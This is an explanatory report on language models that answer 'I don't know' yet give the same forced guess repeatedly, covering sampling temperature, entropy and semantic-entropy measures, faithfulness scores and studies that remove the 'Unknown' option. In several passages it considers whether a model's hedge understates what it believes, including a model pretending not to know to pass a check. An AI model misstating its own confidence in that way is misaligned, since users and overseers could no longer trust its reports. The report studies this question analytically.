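# When a language model says it does not know but keeps giving the same guess

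## What does it mean when a model says it does not know but keeps giving the same guess?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. When a user asks a factual question, the model sometimes replies that it does not know. If the user insists on a guess, the model usually gives one, and if the user repeats this exchange many times, the guesses may be nearly all the same. This interests people who study how honest and reliable these systems are, because it suggests that the model favoured an answer all along.

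Suppose a user asks a model what year two countries signed a minor fishing treaty, and the model replies, "I don't know." The user then asks the same question in twenty new conversations, adding that the reply must name a year. Seventeen replies give 1987, two give 1986 and one gives 1988. Each is a forced guess, an answer given after the user has removed the option of declining. Asking a model the same question many times in separate conversations is called resampling, and answer concentration is how strongly the replies favor a single answer. Its simplest measure is the majority share, which here is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

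Repeated guesses are not always this consistent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. It expressed no doubt even though its answers varied, whereas the model in the treaty case expresses strong doubt while giving nearly the same answer each time.

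### How a model arrives at a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply is therefore one draw from a probability distribution over possible replies, whether it contains a hedge, a guess or both. A model that declines in 60% of conversations will do something else in the other 40%, and a user who asks once cannot tell how often it declines.

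A setting called temperature controls how random the lottery is. The network first gives each token $k$ a raw score $x_k$, and the final step converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Lowering it towards 0 gives the highest-scoring token almost all the probability, and raising it evens the probabilities out. Suppose each year is a single token, and that at a temperature of 1 the model gives 1987 a probability of 50%, 1986 a probability of 30% and 1988 a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 0.25, the same scores give 1987 about 87%, so twenty guesses would contain about seventeen for 1987 instead of about ten. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the model look much more certain without changing the model itself.

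For this reason, Keeling and Street warn against inferring a model's confidence directly from repeated answers. The user chooses the temperature, whereas any confidence the model has must lie in its learned parameters. Top-p, another common setting, causes the same problem. It limits sampling to the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, and a low threshold all but guarantees uniform answers. They recommend a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p threshold of 1, so that sampling follows the probabilities the model learned. The discussion below assumes that the seventeen guesses came from those settings.

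### Grades of hedge

A hedge is any wording that withholds or weakens commitment to an answer. "It was 1987, I think" is a mild hedge, and "possibly 1987, but I may well be wrong" is a stronger one. "I don't know" gives no answer, and this report uses "abstention" only for replies of that kind. Usage varies, however. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a spectrum and counts expressions of uncertainty as partial abstention. Its partial cases include a reply that declines to answer and then guesses anyway. The treaty model does much the same, except that it declines in one conversation and guesses in another.

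Models sometimes refuse to answer for reasons other than ignorance. Wen and colleagues distinguish three reasons for not answering: the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, is not a claim about what the model knows, so extracting a consistent answer later would not show that the refusal understated the model's knowledge.

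Saying that a question has no answer, or no single answer, is different from saying "I do not know". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". If two fishing treaties fit the user's description, a model forced to guess has to choose one, and it may choose the better-known treaty nearly every time. Seventeen answers of 1987 would then be compatible with the original hedge. The user also can't count on the model to point out the ambiguity. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models attempted 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to, and only 27 of those answers first stated an assumed referent or noted the missing context.

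Models' unprompted hedges carry a little information about error. In the same study, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The level of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Because hedging is such a weak guide, it is natural to look at what the model does when someone asks again.

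### Belief, knowledge, correctness and sincerity

Whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do is an open question. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but find the present evidence inconclusive. For most practical purposes, a model's belief can be defined as the answer it favours, together with how strongly it favours it. In an example from Keeling and Street, researchers infer a confidence of around 95% if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, and around 40% if it names him in only 40 and two other directors in the rest. By this definition, the model in the treaty example believes fairly strongly that the answer is 1987.

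Whether the guess is correct depends on when the two countries signed the treaty. If they signed it in 1985, the model's usual guess is wrong, and collecting two thousand more guesses would not reveal the error. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes".

To know a fact, a model must have the correct answer because it learned the fact or can derive it. A model that answered 1987 for every obscure treaty of the period would sometimes be right without knowing the date of any of them. A model can also know a fact when its guesses give no sign of it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports facts for which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists other evidence that models hold more facts than they produce, including work with probes, small classifiers that can read the correct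 answer from a network's internal activity when its output is wrong.

Sincerity depends on whether a speaker believes what they assert. To assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it, which someone reading a sentence aloud from a worksheet does not do. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) sets out this distinction in a study of Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it.

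Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, makes a similar distinction. It applies honesty norms to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both parties understand are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. A plain "I don't know" is a sincere assertion by the model about itself. If the user demands a year, the model's answer is closer to a performative assertion, because the user knows they demanded it. A model that gives both replies has therefore not clearly contradicted itself.

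Saying "I don't know" could still be misleading. Anthropic asks Claude not to convey less confidence in a belief than it has, and counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest when they serve to avoid controversy or placate people. It also allows Claude to keep an opinion to itself. By those standards, "I would rather not guess" could be honest even if the same seventeen guesses made "I don't know" dishonest.

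Answer concentration bears more directly on belief than on the other three, because it is counted from the model's own outputs, and those outputs define belief in the operational sense. Checking whether 1987 is correct requires finding the treaty, deciding whether the model knows the date requires finding out why it favours 1987, and a charge of insincerity requires evidence about how the hedge came about.

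### Signals that need no answer key

For a treaty, the obvious course is to look up the date and ignore the guesses. For questions where nobody can look up the answer, researchers want label-free signals, which they can compute from a model's outputs alone. People are poor judges of a system that outperforms them, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose testing whether its answers are consistent with each other. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check cannot show which. Fluri et al. applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine stronger than any human player, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which should make no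 difference, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

Checks that look for contradictions between a model's replies miss hedging, because two replies can contradict each other only if both commit to an answer. A model that is asked for a year and says "I don't know" hasn't committed to any year, so its reply can't conflict with any other. A model that declined every question would pass every such check, even though it would be useless.

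Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, had to deal with this when they built an automated interrogation for persona agents, which are chatbots that play a specified person and stand in for human research participants. An agent that kept evading questions would have earned what they call "vacuously high" consistency scores. They therefore combined the rate of non-contradiction, $S_{\text{nc}}$, with the share of turns that received a substantive reply, $S_{\text{coop}}$, using the harmonic mean:

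$$IC = \frac{2\,S_{\text{coop}}\,S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

The sessions last 50 turns. An agent that dodged 45 of them and never contradicted itself in the other five would have a perfect non-contradiction rate but a combined score of only about 0.18.

The problem also arises in methods that examine a network's internals. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's knowledge, as distinct from its output, without using any correct answers. They trained a probe to assign a probability $p^+$ to a statement and $p^-$ to its negation, with a penalty of $[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2$ when the two did not add up to 1. This penalty is zero for a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything, which is the numerical equivalent of "I don't know". They therefore added a second penalty, the square of the smaller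 probability, which is 0.25 for that probe and 0 for one that assigns 1 to one side and 0 to the other.

Requiring a guess similarly prevents empty answers in ordinary replies, which leaves something to compare across conversations. But agreement among the replies does not show that they are accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an adjustment that made forecasts more consistent on a given check did not reliably make them more accurate.

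### From hedge to belief, and beyond

In the treaty case, the model hedged but its forced guesses concentrated on 1987, so people infer that the hedge understated its belief. That inference is reasonable under a standard from Yona and colleagues. They hold that "I am uncertain" should mean the model is likely to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again, and "I am confident" should mean it would probably repeat itself. A model that abstains and then gives 1987 in 85% of its guesses falls short of that standard. Its faithfulness gap is the difference between how decisively it words a reply and how consistently it gives the answer.

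The argument has two weaknesses. First, Keeling and Street point out that, even with neutral sampling settings, nobody has yet described a mechanism that would make the spread of answers a reliable sign of a model's confidence. Second, the instruction to name a year is part of the input, so the seventeen guesses come from the distribution that follows that instruction, which may differ from the state that produced "I don't know".

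Giving the same date repeatedly does not establish that the model knows it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a reply to the probe method of Burns and colleagues, shows that features other than knowledge can satisfy the same consistency test, as can arbitrary patterns. Separating knowledge from luck requires additional assumptions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) assumes that, on true-or-false questions, a model without the answer guesses right half the time. If a fraction $P$ of the forced answers is correct, the share the model knew is then $2P - 1$. The pooled estimate was about 32%, with a range from roughly 5% to 67% across models and datasets. The user with the treaty question cannot do this calculation, because they have neither the correct answers nor a known rate of lucky guesses.

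Nothing in the guesses shows that the model had the answer and pretended otherwise, which would require the hedge to have served some purpose, such as passing a check. Calling the model insincere may also overestimate how well it understands assertion. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models and found that they largely recognise Moore's sentences as odd, and accept them far more readily when the speaker is only reading aloud. But when the models interpreted such a sentence, they did not reason from what they themselves would say as speakers. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Models may have learned "I don't know" in a similar way. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a simple habit, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, without drawing on its internal state. A minor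 fishing treaty is the sort of subject that would trigger such a habit, and the resulting hedge would be inaccurate but not deliberately deceptive.

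## How are answer concentration and its gap from the hedge measured?

When seventeen of twenty forced guesses give 1987, the majority share is 85%, whether the other three guesses are all 1986 or three different years. Other measures of concentration distinguish these cases to varying degrees. All of the measures, including the majority share, start from $p_a$, the share of samples that give answer $a$. The majority share is the largest of these shares, $\max_a p_a$.

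The collision index is the chance that two randomly chosen samples agree. For exact probabilities it equals $\sum_a p_a^2$. For a limited set of samples it is better to count pairs:

$$C = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of samples that give answer $a$, and $n$ is the total number of samples. Squaring the observed shares would inflate the result by pairing each sample with itself. The twenty treaty guesses form 190 pairs. The seventeen guesses of 1987 form 136 matching pairs and the two guesses of 1986 form one, so the index is 137/190, or 0.72.

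Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when every sample agrees and 0.69 nats when the samples split evenly between two answers, so low entropy means high concentration. The twenty guesses have an entropy of 0.52 nats.

Entropy is much more sensitive to rare answers than the collision index is. Changing the three stray guesses from all 1986 to three different years would raise the entropy from 0.42 to 0.59 nats, but lower the collision index only from 0.73 to 0.72. This sensitivity makes entropy informative, but also less reliable with few samples, because small samples tend to miss rare answers.

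### Grouping answers by meaning

Applying any of these formulas requires deciding when two replies give the same answer. A program that compared strings would count "1987" and "The year was 1987" as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers after replies with the same meaning are grouped together.

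The procedure first samples a set of replies to one question. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, then compares them in pairs. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two replies go into the same group only if each entails the other. The smaller model receives the question along with each reply, because "Paris" makes no claim without a question such as "What is the capital of France?" To save computation, it compares each new reply with only one member of each existing group.

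The next step is to add up the probabilities of the replies in each group. The probability of a reply $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a group $c$ has the probability

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups, $-\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three separate answers, but 0.33 nats if the first two are grouped, with a combined probability of 0.9.

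Many companies do not reveal token probabilities to users. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore added a version that uses counts, in which a group's probability is the fraction of samples that fall into it. Anyone who can ask a chatbot the same question ten times can compute this version, and they reported that it performs about as well as the original.

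Both papers tested how well semantic entropy predicted errors. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a model from 2022, and took ten answers per question. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the groups did nearly as well on trivia, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on the passages. The model's answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. The later study, published in *Nature*, found an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they note that the method is unsuited to errors a model makes consistently.

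Kuhn and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 worked best for predicting errors, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Lowering the temperature also concentrates the answers, so the best setting for predicting errors can exaggerate how strongly the model favours one of them. A researcher who wants to measure what a model favours should therefore not copy that setting.

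Grouping also introduces mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand, their entailment model matched their labels 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on passages. Dates are especially easy to group wrongly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a probable confabulation. In the treaty case, a few replies of "June 1987" would make the model's answers look less concentrated on 1987 than they were.

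### A worked example with ordinary replies

So far the user has demanded a year every time. Suppose they now ask the plain question in twenty new conversations and allow the model to decline. Twelve replies say "I don't know", seven give 1987 and one gives 1989. The measures depend heavily on how the user treats the twelve hedges.

| Measure | Hedge counted as an answer (20 replies) | Years only (8 replies) |
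|---|---|---|
| Share of 1987 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| Entropy | 0.82 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Collision index | 0.46 | 0.75 |

In the first column, the most common "answer" is "I don't know", with a majority share of 0.60, and the model seems undecided. In the second, it seems to favour 1987 strongly. The entropies are related by an exact identity. The total equals the entropy of the choice between hedging and answering, plus the entropy among the years multiplied by the share of replies that give a year:

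$$0.82 \approx 0.67 + 0.4 \times 0.38$$

About four-fifths of the apparent uncertainty is therefore about whether the model will answer at all, and very little is about which year it will give. The first column is more useful for predicting the next reply, and the second for finding which year the model favours, although the second is based on only eight replies.

### How much eight answers can show

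A standard way to express the uncertainty in a share is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ samples, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Seven out of eight gives an interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. The underlying share of 1987 among answers could thus be little more than half. Seventeen out of twenty gives 0.64 to 0.95, and 85 out of 100 gives 0.77 to 0.91.

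The interval is also slightly too high, because its calculation is based on the user having chosen 1987 before seeing the samples. Picking the most common year after seeing them tends to overestimate that year's share. If a model were equally likely to give either of two years, the more common year in eight samples would still have an average share of 0.64, and at least seven of the eight samples would agree about 7% of the time.

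Entropy is biased in the same direction. Computed directly from observed shares, it comes out too low on average, because a small sample usually misses some of the answers the model could give. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the leading term of this shortfall as $(r-1)/(2n)$ nats, where $r$ is the number of possible answers and $n$ is the number of samples. With eight samples, that is 0.06 nats if the model could give only two years and 0.56 nats if it could give ten. These figures are rough, because the formula holds for large samples. The correction is also hard to apply, because it depends on the number of possible answers, which the user does not know.

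In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the count-based semantic entropy of ten samples, a typical number, with a reference value that used 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. The ten-sample figure was too low on average. They then tried corrections from ecology, where biologists similarly have to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

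One such correction starts from the answers that appear exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them, the Good–Turing method estimates that answers not yet seen have a combined probability of $f_1/n$. Among the eight treaty answers only 1989 appears once, so the estimate is 1/8. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies every observed share by the remainder, $G = 1 - f_1/n$, and gives extra weight to rare answers so that they stand in for the unseen ones:

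$$\hat H = -\sum_a \frac{G p_a \ln(G p_a)}{1-(1-G p_a)^n}$$

For the eight answers, the Chao–Shen correction raises the entropy from 0.38 to 0.61 nats. That is slightly below the 0.69 nats of an even split between two years, though the corrected figure allows for years that have not appeared yet.

McCabe and colleagues modified this estimator to use a better estimate of the number of distinct meanings. The modified version came closer to the reference in every combination of model and dataset they tested, and the gain was largest where many answers were possible. On biomedical questions put to Google's Gemma 3, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69, while on a general question set it fell only from 0.09 to 0.06.

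McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, proposed another way to estimate the unseen probability. Their method starts with a trial value, calculates how much probability a sample of the same size as the real one would miss on average if that value were right, and adjusts the value until the two match. In simulations with ten samples from each of 72 distributions, SENECA had the lowest average error whenever the possible answers outnumbered the samples. McCabe and Huang also note that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, and that those with little bias often vary a great deal from one sample to the next.

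The uncorrected error makes answers look more concentrated than they are, so it can falsely support a suspicion that the model favours one answer. Corrections based on Good–Turing do nothing when every sample agrees, because no answer then appears exactly once. Twenty identical answers give an entropy of zero with or without the correction, but are still compatible with the model giving some other answer up to about 14% of the time. The pair-counting version of the collision index has no such bias, so it is useful alongside entropy when samples are few.

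### Answers that slip through between hedges

Even a large number of volunteered answers might not show what the model would say if it had to guess. The eight years in the example are a selected sample, because they come only from conversations in which the model did not decline. Every conversation began with the same question and the same network, and differed only through the random choice of tokens. Some of those choices may affect both whether the model answers and which year it gives. For instance, a model that writes out its reasoning might sometimes mention a related conference in 1986 and arrive at 1987, and at other times mention nothing useful and decline. The volunteered answers would then come mostly from conversations that included the clue.

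If the user could turn each of the twelve hedges into a guess without changing the other eight replies, the share of 1987 would be 7/20, or 0.35, if none of the new guesses were 1987, and 19/20, or 0.95, if all of them were. The share of 0.875 among volunteered answers lies within that range but doesn't narrow it. Ten of the twelve hedges would have to become 1987 to match the seventeen out of twenty that the user got by demanding a year.

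An instruction that forbids declining can turn hedges into guesses, but it may also change the answers in conversations that would have produced a year anyway. It is therefore best to report volunteered answers and forced guesses separately. If the volunteered answers are concentrated and the forced guesses are scattered, the model probably tends to decline in conversations where no single answer is much more likely than the others.

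### Comparing the wording with the samples

Measuring the faithfulness gap requires putting answer concentration and the wording of the reply on the same scale. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) did this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* with two scores between 0 and 1.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim judging only by the reply's wording. "The year was 1987" scores near 1, and "possibly 1987" might score about 0.5. Intrinsic confidence is the share of further samples that do not contradict the claim. Yona and colleagues drew twenty such samples for each question and used another language model, Gemini Ultra, to score the wording and look for contradictions. Testing for contradiction avoids the problem with dates described above, since "4 August 1961" does not contradict "1961".

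For a reply $R$ that makes a set of claims $\mathcal{A}(R)$, the faithfulness score is

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

A score of 1 means that the wording of every claim matches the model's consistency. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it gives the same score to an underconfident reply and an equally overconfident one. A researcher looking for hedges that understate a belief has to keep the sign of the difference.

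Yona and colleagues left "I don't know" replies out of their scores because such a reply makes no claim about the year, so it has no decisiveness or confidence to measure. These made up about 1% of replies to a plain question and about 10% when the prompt invited the model to express uncertainty. The standard measure of faithful wording therefore covers answers like "possibly 1987" but excludes "I don't know", the strongest hedge.

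Abstentions among the comparison samples cause a further problem. Suppose the model gives one more reply, "possibly 1987", and the user compares it with the twenty replies from the worked example. The confidence in 1987 then depends on how the user counts the twelve hedges.

| Treatment of the twelve hedges | Confidence in 1987 |
|---|---|
| As a competing answer | 0.35 |
| As half in agreement | 0.65 |
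| Left out | 0.875 |
| As not contradicting 1987 | 0.95 |

The last row comes from reading the formula literally, because "I don't know" contradicts no year. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit to samples that the judge marks as neither supporting nor opposing the claim, so its rule would produce the second row if the judge marked the hedges that way. If a reader takes "possibly" to mean about 0.5, the reply overstates the model's confidence according to the first row and understates it according to the other three. A claim that a hedge understated a belief is hard to assess without the rule for counting abstentions.

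### What the scores reveal about current models

To compare models, researchers average faithfulness over many questions. A plain average would favour models that answer consistently, because a consistent model is faithful even if it always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted replies into ten bins by confidence, averaged faithfulness within each bin, and weighted the bins equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG.

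They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness at confidence $v$ is $1 - (1 - v) = v$. But a model that described every answer as a toss-up would have a decisiveness of 0.5 and score 0.75, the most a model can score under the same assumption without adjusting its wording to its confidence. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more often.

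In the 2024 study, five models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on plain questions. None hedged, even when their sampled answers conflicted. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. The models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently. In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

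Liu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The researchers also checked whether each model sounded more decisive on the datasets where its answers were more consistent, and found a statistically clear correlation for only two of the 16. They generated their comparison replies with beam search, which keeps the most probable wordings instead of drawing at random, so their confidence values are not strictly the shares that ordinary resampling would give.

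The proposed remedy, also named MetaFaith, is an instruction that describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 over plain questions while largely preserving accuracy, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. But in tests with four models, the examples alone produced at least about half of the gain over that simple request. With the full instruction, these models scored between 0.63 and 0.75, which a model could also achieve by hedging moderately on every answer. The judges' preference suggests that the replies improved in some way, but does not establish that each hedge matched the model's consistency.

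Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples, gives clearer results. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten replies to each question and measured how often the others contradicted each one. They then rewrote the replies with matching hedges, such as "possible" for a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55 and "very likely" for one between 0.80 and 0.90. Training three models on these replies raised their cMFG from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The two best results, 0.78 and 0.79, are slightly above what a model could score by ignoring its confidence. One of those models kept most of the improvement on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

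All these scores assume that models use hedging words as people do. A model might instead use them in its own consistent way, for example by saying "perhaps" only when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such patterns in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the sampled confidence of the sentences in which a model used it. Within one dataset, the averages for different phrases were close together, so a reader could infer little from a model's choice of "perhaps" over "probably". The averages also shifted between kinds of task. For most models, the order of the phrases by average confidence was fairly stable, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged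 sentences, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for another.

There is some evidence that particular words make readers doubt a model's answer too much. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases and compared them with values fitted to how often models' answers were correct. Models often used words such as "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. A reader would therefore doubt "possibly 1987" more than the model's record with that word justifies. However, the fitted values are based on correctness, not repeated sampling, so they do not directly show that the model would have repeated its answer.

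The same limitation applies to *Wrong with Confidence*, which found that hedging was only a weak sign of error. The study gave five open-weight models 142 questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version. The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers, and more than a third of all hedged answers were right. It is unknown whether the models would give those answers consistently, because the study took only one reply to each prompt, at a temperature of 0, and did not run a planned test of repeated asking. Hedges were also hard to identify, and the two human raters agreed only moderately about which answers contained them until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

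Most of this research has found that models overstate their confidence. By default, they usually sound sure of answers that they would contradict if asked again, and Liu and colleagues measured decisiveness close to 1 even for answers with very low confidence. A low average score is therefore no evidence that a particular hedge concealed a firm belief. That has to be shown for the question at hand, and the eight volunteered answers in the treaty example would not be enough to show it. The 95% interval for the share of answers that gave 1987 begins at 0.53, and on the scale that Eikema and colleagues used, "possible" still fits a confidence of 0.53.

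## How often are models right when they can no longer decline?

In twelve of the twenty conversations in the worked example, the treaty model declined to give a year, so no statistical correction can show which year it would have given. To find out, the user has to remove the option of declining. Researchers have done this with questions whose answers they know. The share of forced guesses that were right ranged from under 5% to over 80%, depending on the model, the questions and how the researchers obtained the guess.

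### Ways to force a guess

If a researcher deletes "unknown" from a list of possible answers, the model has to choose one of the others, and its choice may show only which of them looks least wrong. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions but let the models abstain. They warned the models that no valid option might remain and deducted a point for a wrong choice. On questions the models had reliably solved with the correct option present, GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option 12.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. Choosing an answer from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model believes it.

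The usual way to force an answer to an open question is an instruction such as "You must name a year." A model that has learned nothing about a treaty can still comply by giving a year typical of similar treaties. A milder version leaves out any sentence that permits "unknown" and relies on the model to answer.

The user can also ask for a best guess after the model declines. The model's input then includes its own refusal and a sign that the user wants something else. The wording may also reveal information, such as that the question has an answer. Pressure does not always produce an answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss and by 21 points in Qwen3.5. But that user wanted the model to confirm the claim, and a model may decline simply because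 it cannot do so.

Finally, some software lets a researcher write the first words of the model's reply, such as "The two countries signed the treaty in", and have the model continue. The next token will then usually be a year, and the researcher can read its probability if the software reveals it. The model can't reason before it answers, so this method may miss an answer that the model could have worked out. The opening words can also steer the guess. For example, ending them with "in 19" rules out every other century.

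### Adding and removing "Unknown"

The most detailed study of removing the option to decline is *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues. They gave 1,000 logic questions to each of three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each question listed some facts and asked whether a statement was true or false, and all of them had a definite answer. Half the questions came from FLD, a set of artificial proofs up to 20 steps long, and half from FOLIO, which states its facts in ordinary language.

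When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The fall was largest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, from 61.9% to 23.2%, and smallest for Gemini on FOLIO, from 88.0% to 79.2%. The researchers then required an answer of True or False to the questions the models had declined. The models got 66.1% of them right, where guessing would give 50%. The results for each model and question set ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, was statistically no better than guessing, even though that combination had produced the most abstentions.

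The forcing message probably helped the models. It told them to pay more attention and gave them a second attempt at the proof. It also said that the question could be "reasoned out based on objective factors", which implied that "Unknown" was wrong, because in these questions "Unknown" meant that the facts did not settle the matter. In one published example, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether a list of invented facts implied that "Kendra is presidential". With "Unknown" available, it missed one link in the proof and stopped. When it had to answer, it found a complete proof, using a different chain of facts from the one it had found before the researchers added the option. The model could derive the answer, which counts as knowledge in the sense defined earlier, but it may not have favoured that answer when it declined.

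A rough calculation suggests how much the message and the second attempt contributed. Adding the option turned 34.5% of replies into "Unknown" and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. If the other answers did not change, the models had originally got about 57% of the declined questions right, when they could choose only True or False and received no encouragement. Using 57% instead of 66%, the earlier estimate that the models knew 32% of the answers would fall to about 15%.

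Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words. Models chose "Triangular" and "Cerulean" nearly as often, with a difference of at most 6.2 points in any combination of model and question set. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that having an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever its label. But the instructions still asked whether each statement was true, false or undetermined, and the other two answers had obvious meanings, so a model could infer that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". The test shows that the word itself hardly matters, but it does not show that an extra option would have the same effect if the prompt never mentioned a third verdict.

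The same wording affects how to interpret the models' explanations. The researchers asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the question was too hard for them or the facts were insufficient. Depending on the model and question set, their answer was insufficient facts in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Every question had an answer, so these explanations were wrong, and Ling and colleagues describe them as a failure of self-knowledge. A more ordinary explanation is that a model may conclude that no proof exists when it fails to find one. It would then be mistaken about the puzzle, but its account of why it chose "Unknown" would be accurate.

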